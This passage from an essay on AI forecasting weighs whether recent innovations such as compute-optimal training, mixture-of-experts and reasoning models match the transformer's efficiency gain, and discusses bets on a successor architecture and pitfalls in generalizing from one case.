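|---|---|---|---|
| Better division of compute between parameters and data (2022) | 3.7 at 2023 budgets, 10 or more at the largest | A single idea, close to or above fourfold | A large win, but hardly a big insight |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2 to 20 | Mostly accumulated engineering | A possible large win from an older idea |
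| Reasoning models (2024) | About 10 | A single idea above fourfold, but from a large laboratory | A large win and possibly a big insight |
| Better public training data (2019–2025) | 12 | Many small steps | Many small steps |

The new division of compute came from one team at DeepMind. Forethought, drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the gain was roughly nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP and tenfold or more at the largest recent budgets. A gain that large challenges Christiano's prediction, but it came from correcting a mistake in how people had been training transformers, so the baseline was unusually weak. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted for years because it made little difference in smaller runs and because finding it required many expensive runs.

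Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. Byrnes's upper estimate of a threefold gain allows for later refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Forethought cites two studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies the gain grows with compute, so the larger gain at the smaller budget must partly reflect differences in design or baseline.

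Whatever the size of its gain, mixture-of-experts is too old to be a clean test of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Google's mixture-of-experts translator dates from January 2017, and in 2021 Christiano mentioned the technique alongside the transformer as too small to count as a large jump. If the gain has since reached sevenfold or twentyfold, that took years of engineering and bigger budgets. This is the case Yudkowsky asked about, and it could support either man, depending on whether the gain is credited to the original idea or to the later engineering and spending.

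### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the strongest candidate. Developers train them to write out many steps of reasoning before answering, partly with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct results. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain by fitting a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models such as OpenAI's GPT series. They used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute the ordinary model had actually used. By this method, o1 performed as well on a set of PhD-level science questions as an ordinary model trained with about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Across several benchmarks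 and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

Ho and Berg thought this was plausibly a bigger gain than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison depends on scale. In 2017 the best single LSTM translators needed roughly five to nine times as much compute as the transformer, so the two innovations were about equally large when they appeared. But at 2023 budgets, plain LSTMs would need an estimated hundreds of times as much compute as transformers.

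Part of the reasoning models' gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Splitting a tenfold gain into two equal factors gives about 3.2 each, so training alone would fall just short of Christiano's threshold. But his prediction specified training compute, and o1 probably needed less than 20% more of it than GPT-4o, so the full tenfold gain counts under his wording.

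The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor with reasoning training added and ignores other improvements in training methods, which may make the gain look too small. The gain also varies by task. Performance on mathematics improved a great deal, while about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

Christiano had allowed for giant improvements by groups that are large relative to earlier efforts, and OpenAI was one of the largest laboratories. A tenfold gain from a team of ten would have been stronger evidence against him. Still, a gain roughly as large as the transformer's initial one appeared three years after he predicted that even fourfold gains would become very surprising, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour.

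It is less clear that reasoning models rest on a big insight. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers, so a model must already produce some. Beren Millidge argues that it began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to do this. If so, the jump depended partly on years of gradual improvement in those models.

The effect on overall progress looks more like a change in rate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 points a year on a combined index of benchmarks before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration began some months before o1, so reasoning models can't have started it. The length of task that AI can complete, a separate measure, began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which fits the timing of o1 better. But laboratories were also putting more effort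 into reinforcement learning more broadly, so even an acceleration that coincided with o1 would not show how much one idea contributed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, as a possible test of their views. Yudkowsky thought that a proof before AI had greatly sped up economic growth would fit his view of the future better. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, before any such growth, which slightly favours Yudkowsky on the order of events. But it is little evidence about jumps, because a theorem goes from unproved to proved in one step even if the ability to prove theorems has risen smoothly. Christiano said in 2021 that he would be surprised if one clever idea made the difference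 between a method that could achieve something like this and one that couldn't. To check whether that happened, we would need to know how earlier systems performed on similar problems and which changes made the proof possible.

### Bets on a successor

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a public bet on whether another design will replace the transformer by 1 January 2027. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that mirrors the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on that date, and Rush wins otherwise.

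Potts (2022) interviewed Rush about the bet in *Podcast episode*. Rush had been impressed by S4, a design related to recurrent networks, and hoped that a small academic group could still find something radically new. He had also noticed that the core of the transformer had hardly changed in five years. Even so, he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies plan very large training runs years ahead and avoid risky changes. Chip designers may also build hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives even harder to try. Rush therefore saw the bet as partly about the sociology of science. Losing it would be only weak evidence that no better design exists.

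Forecasters have favoured Frankle, by very different margins. Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, gave him a 64% chance in April 2026. On Metaculus, the forecast for *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) was 98% in November 2025, but it came from only 19 people. Unclear terms may explain some of the difference. Rush has said that a mixture-of-experts model counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers, but the wager's short proposition doesn't settle how to count a hybrid that uses attention in a quarter of its layers.

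One trader on Manifold stopped betting against transformers for a different reason. They expected researchers to work on better reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. If that is right, Frankle could win even if the field has had another jump as large as the transformer.

People are much less confident over longer periods. Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. It counts a model as a transformer only if attention is the main way information moves between positions, but variants such as linear attention qualify.

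Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture that would be "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs. He suggested using AI to look for it. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treated this as a retreat by a company that had relied on scaling. But Altman also called bets against scaling language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Altman's two statements are compatible, because a better architecture could make further scaling more productive, as the transformer did.

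Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* also predicts a successor to the transformer. It argues that recent papers have proved mathematical limits on what transformers can do, and that better data and engineering can't remove them. Such limits give researchers a reason to look for another design, but they don't determine how large the gain would be or when it would come.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, and in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he concludes that progress after such a change would be sudden. He starts from a view he loosely associates with Christiano, that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Byrnes thinks the small gains since 2018 support this view, and he expects that developers would quickly make a new approach efficient too. Forecasters can therefore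 use the same small gains to predict either gradual or abrupt progress, depending on whether they expect another paradigm.

### Mistakes in generalizing from the transformer

The transformer is a single case, so it gives only a very rough estimate of how often innovations of its size occur. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, and exactly one arrived in the past ten years, a 95% interval for the average gap between them runs from about two years to about 400. The real uncertainty is even greater, because forecasters chose the transformer as an example after it had turned out to be important. Adding reasoning models to the count narrows the interval, but the estimate then depends on whether they are a big enough innovation to include.

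A larger set of cases may be less relevant to AI. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 conversation, argued that the technologies people have explored so far, including those in computer science, rarely depended on one huge leap. He therefore thought forecasters should heavily penalize any scenario in which an unprecedented algorithmic jump coincides with the arrival of AGI. Rob Bensinger, who also took part, doubted that the history of ships or bridges should change anyone's view of AI very much, given what we can learn by studying AI systems and human intelligence directly. A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence, but should give more weight to innovations in machine learning that people found and measured in similar ways.

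Small experiments can also miss an idea that becomes valuable at scale. Suppose a new design is exactly as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its relative efficiency grows as compute to the power 0.28, as the transformer's did against the LSTM. In a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would need 3.6 times as much compute to match the old design, and most teams would drop it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need only one-thirteenth as much. Reasoning training may be a real example, since Epoch AI suggests that it would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

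Small-scale results also often overstate how much an innovation will help at large scale. The same review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought cites an experiment in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. Forecasters should therefore ask for results at several compute budgets and be wary of a single multiplier. Forethought adds that larger budgets may make new kinds of improvement possible, so the number of large ideas found so far could be a poor guide to how many remain.

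The choice of baseline can also create a trend. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year with small budgets and public recipes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the much higher figure in its title by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score. Both figures estimate gains in efficiency, but they compare different models on different tests, and neither is a count of new ideas.

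The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how misleading a total can be. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, and a small open model called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
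|---|---:|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better model designs and training algorithms | 5 |
| Software that uses the hardware more efficiently | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

On this breakdown, better algorithms brought a fivefold saving, through many separate changes to a design that was already a transformer. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall to better algorithms would expect them to bring another 600-fold saving over the next seven years.
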